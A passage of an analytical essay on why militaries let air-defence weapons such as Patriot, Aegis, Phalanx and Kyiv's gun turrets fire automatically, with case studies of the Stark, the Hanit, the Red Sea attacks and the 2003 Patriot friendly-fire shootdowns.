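# When militaries let machines decide to fire: threatened assets, the cost of error and desperation in war

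## What is handed over, by whom and when

Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it can select a target and fire without a person approving that shot. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to do this. Armed forces have owned autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to defend ships, bases and cities against missiles and aircraft. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Many have an automatic mode, in which the weapon fires at whatever meets its programmed criteria.

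The practice grew out of defence against mass attack. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, begins its history with an American torpedo of 1943 that steered itself towards the sound of German submarines. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then the fear of atomic bombers, pushed American forces to automate air defence. In the 1980s the US Army's Patriot missile batteries and the US Navy's Aegis warships entered service with automatic modes for saturation attacks, in which more missiles or aircraft arrive at once than operators can handle one by one.

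A military that has an automatic firing mode may still choose not to use it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, reports that crews at first had guidance to leave automatic mode off, but then used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Three conditions affect this choice: how soon a force may lose something valuable, what would follow if the machine fired at the wrong thing, and how desperate a losing side has become. Their effects depend on which part of an engagement the machine takes over and who hands it over.

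### One engagement, step by step

An air-defence engagement has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, follows an imaginary cruiser through them off a hostile coast. A receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of the coast and matches it against a library of known radars. The ship's long-range search radar then finds a faint return on the same bearing. A more precise radar measures the contact's height, course and speed, and the contact becomes a track. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, describes a track as the sum of what the combat system knows about one object.

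The signal turns out to come from a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Identification is easy in the story, but a real screen may also show airliners, friendly aircraft and debris. Bath notes that a ship generally has to devote extra sensor time to a track before anyone can be confident what it is.

Then the aircraft's radar stops sweeping and fixes on one target, a sign that the pilot is about to launch. The tactical action officer, who controls the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, concludes under the rules of engagement that the pilot has hostile intent. The officer chooses a surface-to-air missile and authorises "batteries release". The missile flies towards an intercept point the computer has calculated, and the ship sends it corrections on the way. The crew assess the result by watching on radar as the target falls into the sea.

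Computers already do most of this work. The officer judges intent, chooses a weapon and gives permission to fire, and a machine can take over all three tasks. Bath explains that the combat system holds a set of rules, called doctrine, and compares each track's identity, type and movement with those rules to decide whether to engage. In automatic mode, the weapon fires when a track satisfies the rules, without an order.

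Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence, can detect, track and fire at missiles on its own. In the cycle that Watts and Bode reproduce, its search radar picks up a missile at ten miles and a second radar locks on at five. The gun opens fire at about two miles, continues until it has stopped the missile, and then turns to the next one. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers those ten miles in about a minute and the last two in ten or twelve seconds.

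Lost seconds matter more than they might seem to, because ships defend themselves in layers, with long-range missiles first and guns or jamming last. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability P of destroying an entire raid, which in slightly shorter notation is:

P = [1 − (1 − k)^L]^N

In the formula, k is the chance that one layer destroys one attacker, L is the number of layers and N is the number of attackers. If there are five attackers and each layer has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one of them, three layers have about a 96 percent chance of destroying the whole raid, two layers about 82 percent, and one layer about 33 percent. A crew that deliberates until the outer layer can no longer fire loses a good deal of protection, and a second such delay would probably let at least one attacker through. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, which real ones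 may not, and it does not account for shooting at the wrong object.

A mistaken engagement is an attack on the wrong object, such as a friendly aircraft, an airliner or the ship of a state not at war. In 2003, for example, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet. A missed engagement is a failure to fire in time at a real attacker, as when two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark in 1987.

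### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine may find a target and recommend a shot, but a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it; US policy calls this operator-supervised. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) draws much the same division from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It classes fire-and-forget missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons because a person picks the target before the missile homes in on it unaided.

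Patriot can work with a person in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, Hawley explains, the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode. The modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time. Choosing between them is partly a choice between risking a missed engagement in semi-automatic mode and a mistaken one in automatic mode when the crew fails to act.

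The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one, without human approval. Full delegation was a fairly easy decision because there was almost nothing the mine could hit by mistake. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken engagement as extremely low because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields lay.

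When a person is on the loop, supervising a weapon and able to intervene, their control can shrink until it hardly differs from none. According to Watts and Bode, operators of the French Crotale missile system have only a veto, and only for a limited time. Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a machine through long quiet periods and then stepping in, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

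Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect new technology to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions will still need a human on the loop. That may hold for a commander directing a battle, but Patriot's automatic mode was already deciding individual shots in 1991, with a human on the loop who could veto them.

### The main weapons

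Much of the public record on these weapons comes from manufacturers and the trade press, and Watts and Bode warn that it is sometimes vague or contradictory. It shows fairly well which weapons have an automatic mode but is a poor guide to how often crews use that mode.

Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are rapid-fire ship guns with their own radars, used against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Both have automatic modes, and Goalkeeper reacts in five or six seconds. SeaRAM, a variant of Phalanx, replaces the gun with eleven small missiles and can also engage targets by itself.

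**Aegis** links the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers and of several allied fleets. Its radar can handle more than 100 tracks, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In the manual and semi-automatic modes, and in the more automated Auto SM mode, a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that fits the rules the crew have activated, unless someone stops it. American carriers and amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System instead. According to a Navy training page, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, that system either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams and launches decoys by itself.

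**Patriot** is a land-based missile battery used against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley considers its automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that its rules cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, but he accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part directly. Israel's Arrow also defends against ballistic missiles and has an automatic mode, yet according to early reports, officers decided when to launch, so speed alone may not force militaries to let the machine decide.

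**Short-range rocket defence.** Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and saves its interceptors for those heading towards people or important sites. It has manual and automatic modes. In 2020 the Pentagon described it as always having a person in the loop, though Watts and Bode point out that this person has only a short time to approve a shot.

**Vehicle protection systems** guard a single tank or troop carrier. Israel's Trophy detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile by radar and fires a burst of metal at it within a fraction of a second. Crews normally use these systems in automatic mode, so the decision left to them is whether to switch the system on.

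**Loitering munitions** fly over an area in search of a target and then dive on it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Other models could do more by themselves than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the head of Anduril, an American arms company, said that operators of its Altius drones still make the final decision. Accounts conflict about Russia's V2U, which has been used against Ukraine since 2025. It can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it fully autonomous in one sentence but says in another that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

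**Interceptor drones** are small, fast aircraft that chase attack drones and ram them or explode beside them. Most still have a person in the loop. A pilot usually flies them by video link, and on some models software steers the last stretch. The main pressure for change is the number of attacking drones. CSIS estimates that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, wants defences that identify a threat and select the right interceptor themselves (Defense One, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, 2025).

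### Three moments of delegation

Different people hand authority to the machine in stages, often years apart. Designers and policymakers begin this by building an automatic mode and approving it. Patriot's engineers adapted theirs from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley observes that tolerance for risk is very high in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and ambiguous, and he believes the Army never fully grasped the difference. Patriot got the automatic mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. Today a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update that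 directive within 90 days.

A commander then sets the conditions for using the mode. Early guidance for Patriot kept automatic mode off, but the Army came to rely on it after 1991. In 2003, after the loss of the British jet, units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

Commanders also set a weapons control status, a standing order on when air defences may fire. Under "hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "tight", they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows the air defence commander to delegate authority over this status to the tactical level. The status is separate from the automatic mode, so a battery at "free" may still have a person approving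 every shot. A battery in automatic mode may have rules that let it fire only at ballistic missiles.

Last, an operator switches the mode on, perhaps with seconds to think, after other people have made most of the choice. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is close to all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper calling for certification before contracts, argues that fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for later oversight. Patriot's history partly supports this. Commanders changed how crews used the system without waiting for a new one, but they relied on crude measures, such as disabling the launchers, because the designers had provided few finer controls.

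The conditions that favour or discourage delegation also affect designers, commanders and operators differently. Designers plan for the loss of a valuable asset as a general possibility. For example, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and the shock helped spur the development of Phalanx. A commander estimates the risk of such a loss over the coming days, while an operator has to respond to a track ten miles away.

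Fear of a mistaken engagement probably has the most effect early, when there is time to act on it. Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that had passed its tests, because they judged the risk of mistaken engagements too high, especially over larger search areas or longer flights. A commander with the same worry can tighten the weapons control status or keep friendly aircraft away, but an operator can do little except hesitate.

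Desperation can also affect decisions at every level. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the Pentagon's senior review for "urgent military need", a commander who is losing may loosen the standing orders, and a frightened crew may leave the switch on. Evidence from officers answering a survey about policy may not hold for an operator with ten seconds left, because they face different choices.

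## The imminent loss of a valuable asset

A crew that keeps a weapon out of automatic mode accepts some risk of firing too late. How much this should worry a commander depends on asset vulnerability, which covers both how likely the force is to lose a ship, base, vehicle or headquarters soon and how much the loss would matter. Commanders have not consistently delegated more to machines when the asset was more valuable. Missiles have hit two expensive warships whose automatic guns were idle, while tank crews routinely let a machine defend a single vehicle.

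### The parts of asset vulnerability

A rough formula puts the parts together:

expected loss = p × s × L

Here p is the chance that an attack is under way or about to start, s is the chance that it gets through the defences, and L is the harm if it does.

L covers the asset's price, the time needed to replace it and the lives aboard. Price doesn't determine replacement time, since a government can find the money for a destroyer in a week and still wait years for a shipyard to build it. The chance of getting through, s, depends on the warning time, the number of attackers and the defences that remain if the one in question fails. If a destroyer's last gun misses, no defences remain, and the crew can only brace for the hit and fight the fire.

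An automatic mode can reduce only s, and only when a person would have reacted too slowly to stop the attacker. It does not help a ship whose gun is broken or cannot point at the missile. A large L makes any reduction in s worth more, but if the commander believes p is close to zero, the product is close to zero too, however valuable the ship.

### How long a person has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A ship's radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√h + √m) kilometres, where h and m are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres up can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres from about 27 kilometres (17 miles) away.

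According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the French Exocet flies at about 600 miles per hour, which is ten miles a minute. If Phalanx has to open fire when the missile is two miles away, the time between detection and firing is the detection distance minus two miles, divided by the missile's speed. The faster missile in the table is supersonic and flies at 1,500 miles per hour.

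| Where the ship detects the missile | Time left at 600 mph | Time left at 1,500 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 17 miles (radar horizon) | 90 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 10 miles (reach of Phalanx's search radar) | 48 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 5 miles | 18 seconds | 7 seconds |

These times are upper limits, because a radar may need several sweeps to pick a small missile out of the waves.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded US naval forces in the Middle East, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that captains in the Red Sea had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. A crew working at that pace has enough time to approve a shot at a subsonic missile detected at ten miles, barely enough time if it is detected at five, and too little time if a supersonic missile is detected at five miles.

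An unprepared crew needs far longer. On the frigate Stark in 1987, a sailor had to go from the operations room up to the deck to arm the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. That took about 45 seconds, nearly all the time the crew would have had if they had detected the missile at ten miles. Readiness therefore matters as much as the mode switch, because a prepared crew can keep a person in the loop against threats that an unprepared crew would have to leave to the machine.

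### The Stark

In May 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. Iraq had flown 330 anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. None was an American warship, and US forces regarded Iraq as almost an ally.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation of what followed, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out the opinions. The Stark's officers had plenty of general warning. Before the ship joined the force in the Gulf, a briefer told them that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before the strike, the captain, Glenn Brindel, attended another briefing on Iraqi attack flights. The rules of engagement gave him the right to defend the ship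 and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

On the evening of 17 May an American radar aircraft reported an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. At about 8.15 Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, to watch it closely. At 8.50 the technician who operated Phalanx left for the toilet and did not return in time. At 8.58, about when the captain went to his cabin, the ship's own radar picked up the fighter 70 nautical miles away.

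At 9.03, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The Mirage launched its first Exocet at 9.07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, but the watch at first took it for a vessel.

Moncrief noticed the turn at about the same time. He had an ensign telephone the captain, who did not answer, and then told the ensign to take over the weapons control console, where the ship's second-in-command was sitting and had to get up. At 9.08 the Mirage fired again, while the Stark was sending the first of two radio warnings. The first missile hit at 9.09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. The first warhead failed to explode, but burning propellant from both missiles set fire to the crew's sleeping quarters. The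 Stark, which had not fired a shot, lost 37 sailors, and the Navy initially estimated that repairs would cost $142 million, give or take 40 percent.

Three days later Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. If so, the crew had feared a mistaken engagement more than losing the ship, and Phalanx failed to engage the missile as a result. Harry Summers, an Army colonel and military writer, defended the captain in *Stark Tragedy*. He argued that automatic mode would have endangered the friendly aircraft common in the area, and that choosing it would have been derelict. A year later the cruiser Vincennes destroyed an airliner in the same waters, which showed that the danger was real.

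U.S. Navy investigators found instead that Phalanx was in stand-by during the entire attack, and that neither Moncrief nor the technician on watch even switched it to manual. They also found that Brindel was in his cabin when the missile struck, although he had told reporters he was in the command centre. He later told congressional investigators that he had been in his quarters. The Navy's version deserves more weight, since its investigators cross-examined the participants and checked their testimony against recordings of radio traffic.

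In manual the gun would not have opened fire, but its radar should still have tracked the missile and sounded an alarm, according to defence sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Worry about friendly aircraft is therefore a good reason to avoid automatic, but it does not explain why the captain would choose stand-by over manual. An industry source in the same report doubted that the worry justified avoiding even automatic, since a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. Brindel may have described the ship's usual practice honestly, but the gun was more likely in stand-by that night because nobody on watch expected an attack.

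It is also uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The gun had been intermittently failing an operability test because of what turned out to be a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measures its elevation. Brindel knew of the fault but did not report it, because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in an emergency setting and a spare part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* noted that the ship's readiness report on the day of the attack listed no problem with Phalanx. Other sources close to the inquiry insisted that the gun would have worked if someone had flipped the switch.

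Even a working gun might not have been able to fire. The Phalanx was at the back of the ship, and the missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the gun's firing arc, and may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. The Stark held the same course from 8.58 until the second missile hit, and never turned to give its weapons a clear shot.

The crew also had more time than it first appeared. According to early reports, the Mirage fired from 11 or 12 miles, and Summers estimated that the captain had some 60 seconds to respond. The Naval Institute's analysis puts the first launch at 22.5 nautical miles, a distance the Exocet would cover in about two and a half minutes. The crew had four minutes from the time the Mirage turned. Three days before, another Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, whose crew requested identification, turned broadside,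 loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. Those steps posed almost no risk to friendly aircraft, and the Iraqi pilot never turned towards the ship.

Brindel and Moncrief accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, and received letters of reprimand from the Navy. Brindel retired at a lower rank and Moncrief resigned. A Navy review had recommended courts-martial, but the admiral in charge decided against them, partly because nobody had considered the source of the attack likely to be hostile. In terms of the formula, L was large and s was close to one, but the crew had put p near zero.

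### The Hanit

According to the Naval Institute's analysis, much of this comes from peacetime habits, because a navy at peace has to restrain its combat instincts and officers need time to shed that restraint when fighting begins. The Israeli corvette Hanit is a useful test of this argument, because Israel was already at war when a missile hit the ship.

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, the Israeli warship Hanit was blockading the coast off Beirut. Hezbollah hit it with a C-802, a Chinese-designed anti-ship missile supplied by Iran, and killed four of the crew. The ship carried the Phalanx gun and Barak, an Israeli missile for shooting down other missiles, but the crew had neither ready to fire automatically.

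Israeli accounts gave two reasons. The navy did not believe that Hezbollah had such a missile, and Israeli aircraft were flying so close to the ship that an automatic defence might have shot at one of them. The same fear of hitting friendly aircraft appears in both cases, which were twenty years apart and involved different navies. But the first reason was enough by itself, because if no missile could come, even a slight risk to a friendly pilot would justify leaving the defences off. The second would have been tested only if the captain had believed Hezbollah had the missile and kept the system off anyway.

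These two ships are famous because missiles hit them, so they are no guide to how often crews leave such defences off, or how often that does no harm. They do show that having a valuable ship and lives at risk near an active war is not enough to make a crew delegate the decision to fire; someone also has to believe that an attack is coming.

### The Red Sea

From October 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at merchant ships in the Red Sea and at the American destroyers protecting them. The destroyer Carney shot down the first of these weapons on 19 October, and US crews kept shooting them down for more than a year.

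The Navy has not published which mode its ships used in each engagement. Cooper's description of captains with 9 to 15 seconds to decide suggests that a person approved many of the longer-range shots. The engagement most likely to have been automatic was on 30 January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before Phalanx destroyed it. A missile at the Exocet's speed covers a mile in six seconds, and hardly anyone could notice the threat, decide and order the gun to fire in that time. Phalanx was therefore probably in automatic mode, which would mean the crew made their decision when they switched it on. No official account of the shot confirms this.

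If the inference is right, the crews delegated the decision to fire according to the layer of defence. The Gravely had the same value and the same 300 or so people aboard whether a missile was 50 miles away or one. At one mile, however, there was no time left for a human to decide and no other defence if the gun missed.

### The gun turrets around Kyiv

Ukraine faces the most attackers. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones, about 230 a day, and more than 2,100 missiles in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Attacks come in waves, and one night's raid involved 656 drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast*.

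Until the summer of 2026, Ukraine shot down most of Russia's attack drones with interceptor drones. Then Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered models, which most interceptors cannot catch. These fly three to four times faster than the older ones, according to Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026). In early October, President Zelensky announced that the capital had more than twelve automated gun turrets and that the surrounding region would get eight more. The next day, the air force said turrets had already shot down jet-powered drones, including the new Geran-5, according to Farrell (2026) in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. By the end of the month, the defence ministry claimed that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Dozens of Russian drones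 fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*.

The best-documented model is Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a turret that can turn in any direction. The turret uses radar data to turn toward a drone. A camera then locates the drone, and software tracks it, calculates its speed and path, corrects for the wind and aims the gun ahead of it.

It is less clear how far Ukraine lets its turrets decide when to fire. The Kyiv Post quotes the developers as saying in 2025 that the turret "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires. All autonomously". The U.S. Army's research summary *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also describes it as engaging targets autonomously. UNITED24 Media's account of October 2026 has an operator who "simply monitors the system", which would put a person on the loop, though the passage is mainly about aiming. Officials around Kyiv have called their turrets "automated remote-controlled",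 which could mean that a person fires them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026) reports that the operator of a different turret, which more than ten front-line units were using by May, presses a button to confirm each strike. When the air force spokesman said that artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error", he was talking about hitting the target. There is solid evidence that aiming is automated, but most of the evidence that the decision to fire is automated comes from people with a product to promote.

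The speed of the drones does not settle the question either. Suppose the gun is effective out to 1.5 kilometres. An older Shahed, flying straight at the turret at less than 200 kilometres per hour, needs at least 27 seconds to cross that distance. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, and crosses it in nine to eleven seconds. No gunner can reliably aim by hand at something that fast, but someone watching a screen could still press a button, particularly if the radar had alerted them. By taking over the aiming, the software may give a person time to decide that they would not otherwise have had.

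A wrong shot over Kyiv is also fairly unlikely to hit an aircraft with people in it, because Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022. The danger to bystanders comes mainly from wreckage and exploding warheads, which is why officials tell residents to stay away from windows, as an air force reserve officer explains in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). That danger exists whether a person or a machine fires the gun. Since attack is near-certain in Kyiv and the expected harm from a wrong shot is low, we cannot tell from its turrets how much risk commanders would have accepted to protect the city if airliners had been overhead.

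### Does a more valuable asset get more automation?

None of these cases isolates the effect of an asset's value, which would require keeping the weapon, the warning time and the risk of error the same. Comparing them still counts against the simple claim that militaries hand over the decision to fire more readily when the threatened asset is more valuable. Trophy, which protects three or four people in a tank, normally runs in automatic, while officers reportedly kept the launch decision for Arrow, which protects whole cities. The difference fits the warning time each system has, since a tank crew has no time to approve a shot, but a ballistic missile fired from far away gives officers several minutes.

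Price probably does affect delegation, but indirectly. Sky Sentinel costs around $150,000 and can fire repeatedly, while a single jet-powered drone costs between $100,000 and $200,000. Ukraine has too few air-defence missiles to use one on every drone, and according to the US Army summary, the turret is valuable partly because it saves those missiles for more advanced threats. The missiles are thus a valuable asset that the turret protects. But a cheap gun has a short range, which leaves only seconds in which to fire and so makes automation attractive. A commander with unlimited long-range missiles could engage the same drones much farther out, giving a person time to approve each shot.

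Lives seem to matter more directly, though the evidence is thin. The turrets stand close to critical infrastructure and civilian utilities that serve far more people than live nearby, and US policy treats supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles more leniently than most other autonomous weapons. But the crews of the Stark and the Hanit did not have their guns in automatic, even though there were lives aboard to protect. Those lives raise the stakes once a crew believes in the threat.

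Valuable assets also get more supervision. The Stark had a captain, a second-in-command, a tactical action officer, a weapons control officer and a technician, any of whom might have prepared the gun. A large warship has radars and missiles good enough to engage at long range, and enough officers to supervise each step. A tank crew has neither the time nor the spare people. Higher value can therefore mean less delegation to machines in the outer layers of a defence, even when the last layer is fully automatic. But more supervisors do not guarantee better supervision. The Stark's second-in-command stood in the operations room for about five minutes before the attack without finding out what was going on.

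Operators are under almost no pressure to protect a cheap drone with nobody aboard, because if one hesitates and loses it, the force has lost only a small sum and can send another. The operator of an interceptor drone, however, stands to lose whatever the incoming drone is going to hit. In a combat trial near Kharkiv, an interceptor automated 95 percent of an engagement against a Shahed and left the operator one click.

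Attack drones protect nothing, but they are still becoming more autonomous, and the main reason seems to be that enemies can jam their radio links. Jamming cuts off the operator, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself does not need the link. The Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that such drones may leave no video or operator logs, so investigators would struggle to establish whether a strike was lawful. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has been testing software that picks out people, but its staff still have a pilot confirm each strike. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that this confirmation is now an ethical choice rather than a technical requirement, and that the software still cannot reliably tell friendly troops from enemy ones by camera.

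## The cost of a mistaken engagement

The Stark's captain and Israeli accounts of the Hanit both cited fear of hitting harmless aircraft as a reason to avoid automatic mode. How much weight that fear deserves depends on three quantities:

expected cost of error = N × q × C

The expected harm from mistaken engagements depends on how many harmless objects pass within the weapon's reach, how likely it is to fire at each one, and how much harm it does each time. The US Navy could leave its CAPTOR mines unsupervised because almost no harmless objects came within their reach. In Iraq in 2003, the chance that a Patriot battery would fire at any one harmless aircraft sounds very low, but so many passed within reach that the batteries still killed three allied airmen.

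### What a wrong shot can cost

The worst result of a mistaken engagement is usually death. Fighter crews can sometimes eject, as nine Americans have done since December 2024 after friendly forces targeted them. An airliner may carry hundreds of passengers who have no way to eject. Its pilots also have fewer ways to correct the mistake, because they have no military identification codes and may not hear a warning on a military radio channel.

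A mistaken shot also leaves a crew with fewer interceptors for the next raid, and replacements may take years to produce. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the European manufacturer MBDA needed 30 months to produce an Aster interceptor in 2025, down from 42 in 2022.

Allies may stop trusting a weapon that fires on them by mistake. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home from the Iraq war, according to UPI (2003). A Patriot killed him soon afterwards. Benjamin Lambeth, an airpower analyst quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reports that allied crews became noticeably more stressed whenever they flew within Patriot's range. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some dropped chaff, manoeuvred violently and called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock, which left them little time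 for anything else.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* lists hesitation to use supporting weapons, closer supervision of units and a loss of initiative among the effects of friendly fire within a force. These effects make commanders less willing to delegate to people as well as to machines. In the extreme case, commanders restrict a weapon so tightly that it no longer protects anyone, as nearly happened with Patriot in 2003.

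### The Tornado

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot nevertheless shot down two friendly jets because its computers had labelled each as a missile, and rules against shooting at aircraft give little protection to an aircraft with the wrong label.

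The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's account of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructs how the system went wrong.

Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. Programmers based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending towards the battery met them. The board of inquiry thought criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter.

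Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the error. In IFF, a radar sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is simpler and unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

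The crew had little to go on except a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine was firing by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

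The crew could still have waited: the British board found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. With a minute, the crew could have watched the track for a while, but with ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the computer's classification.

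The Patriot crew appear to have made the final decision. The Defense Science Board describes the system's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, but in the British account the crew launched the missile after the track had met every criterion. US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, having a human in the loop did not help much, because the crew got nearly all their information from the system.

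### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a "second look" before anything fired. Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s, with White in one of them, were passing Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's version of events. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the fighting, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report reinforced the others. The command centre then ordered two launches.

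Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference, rather than White's jet, produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile switched on its own seeker near the expected intercept point, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on White's aircraft.

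Hawley's version explains more than Central Command's published summary, which left unclear how operators could have mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. The interference in Hawley's version could have produced a track that looked like a missile from the start. His team had also read documents from the official inquiries. In both accounts, the operators believed the track, and having several people look at it did not expose the mistake.

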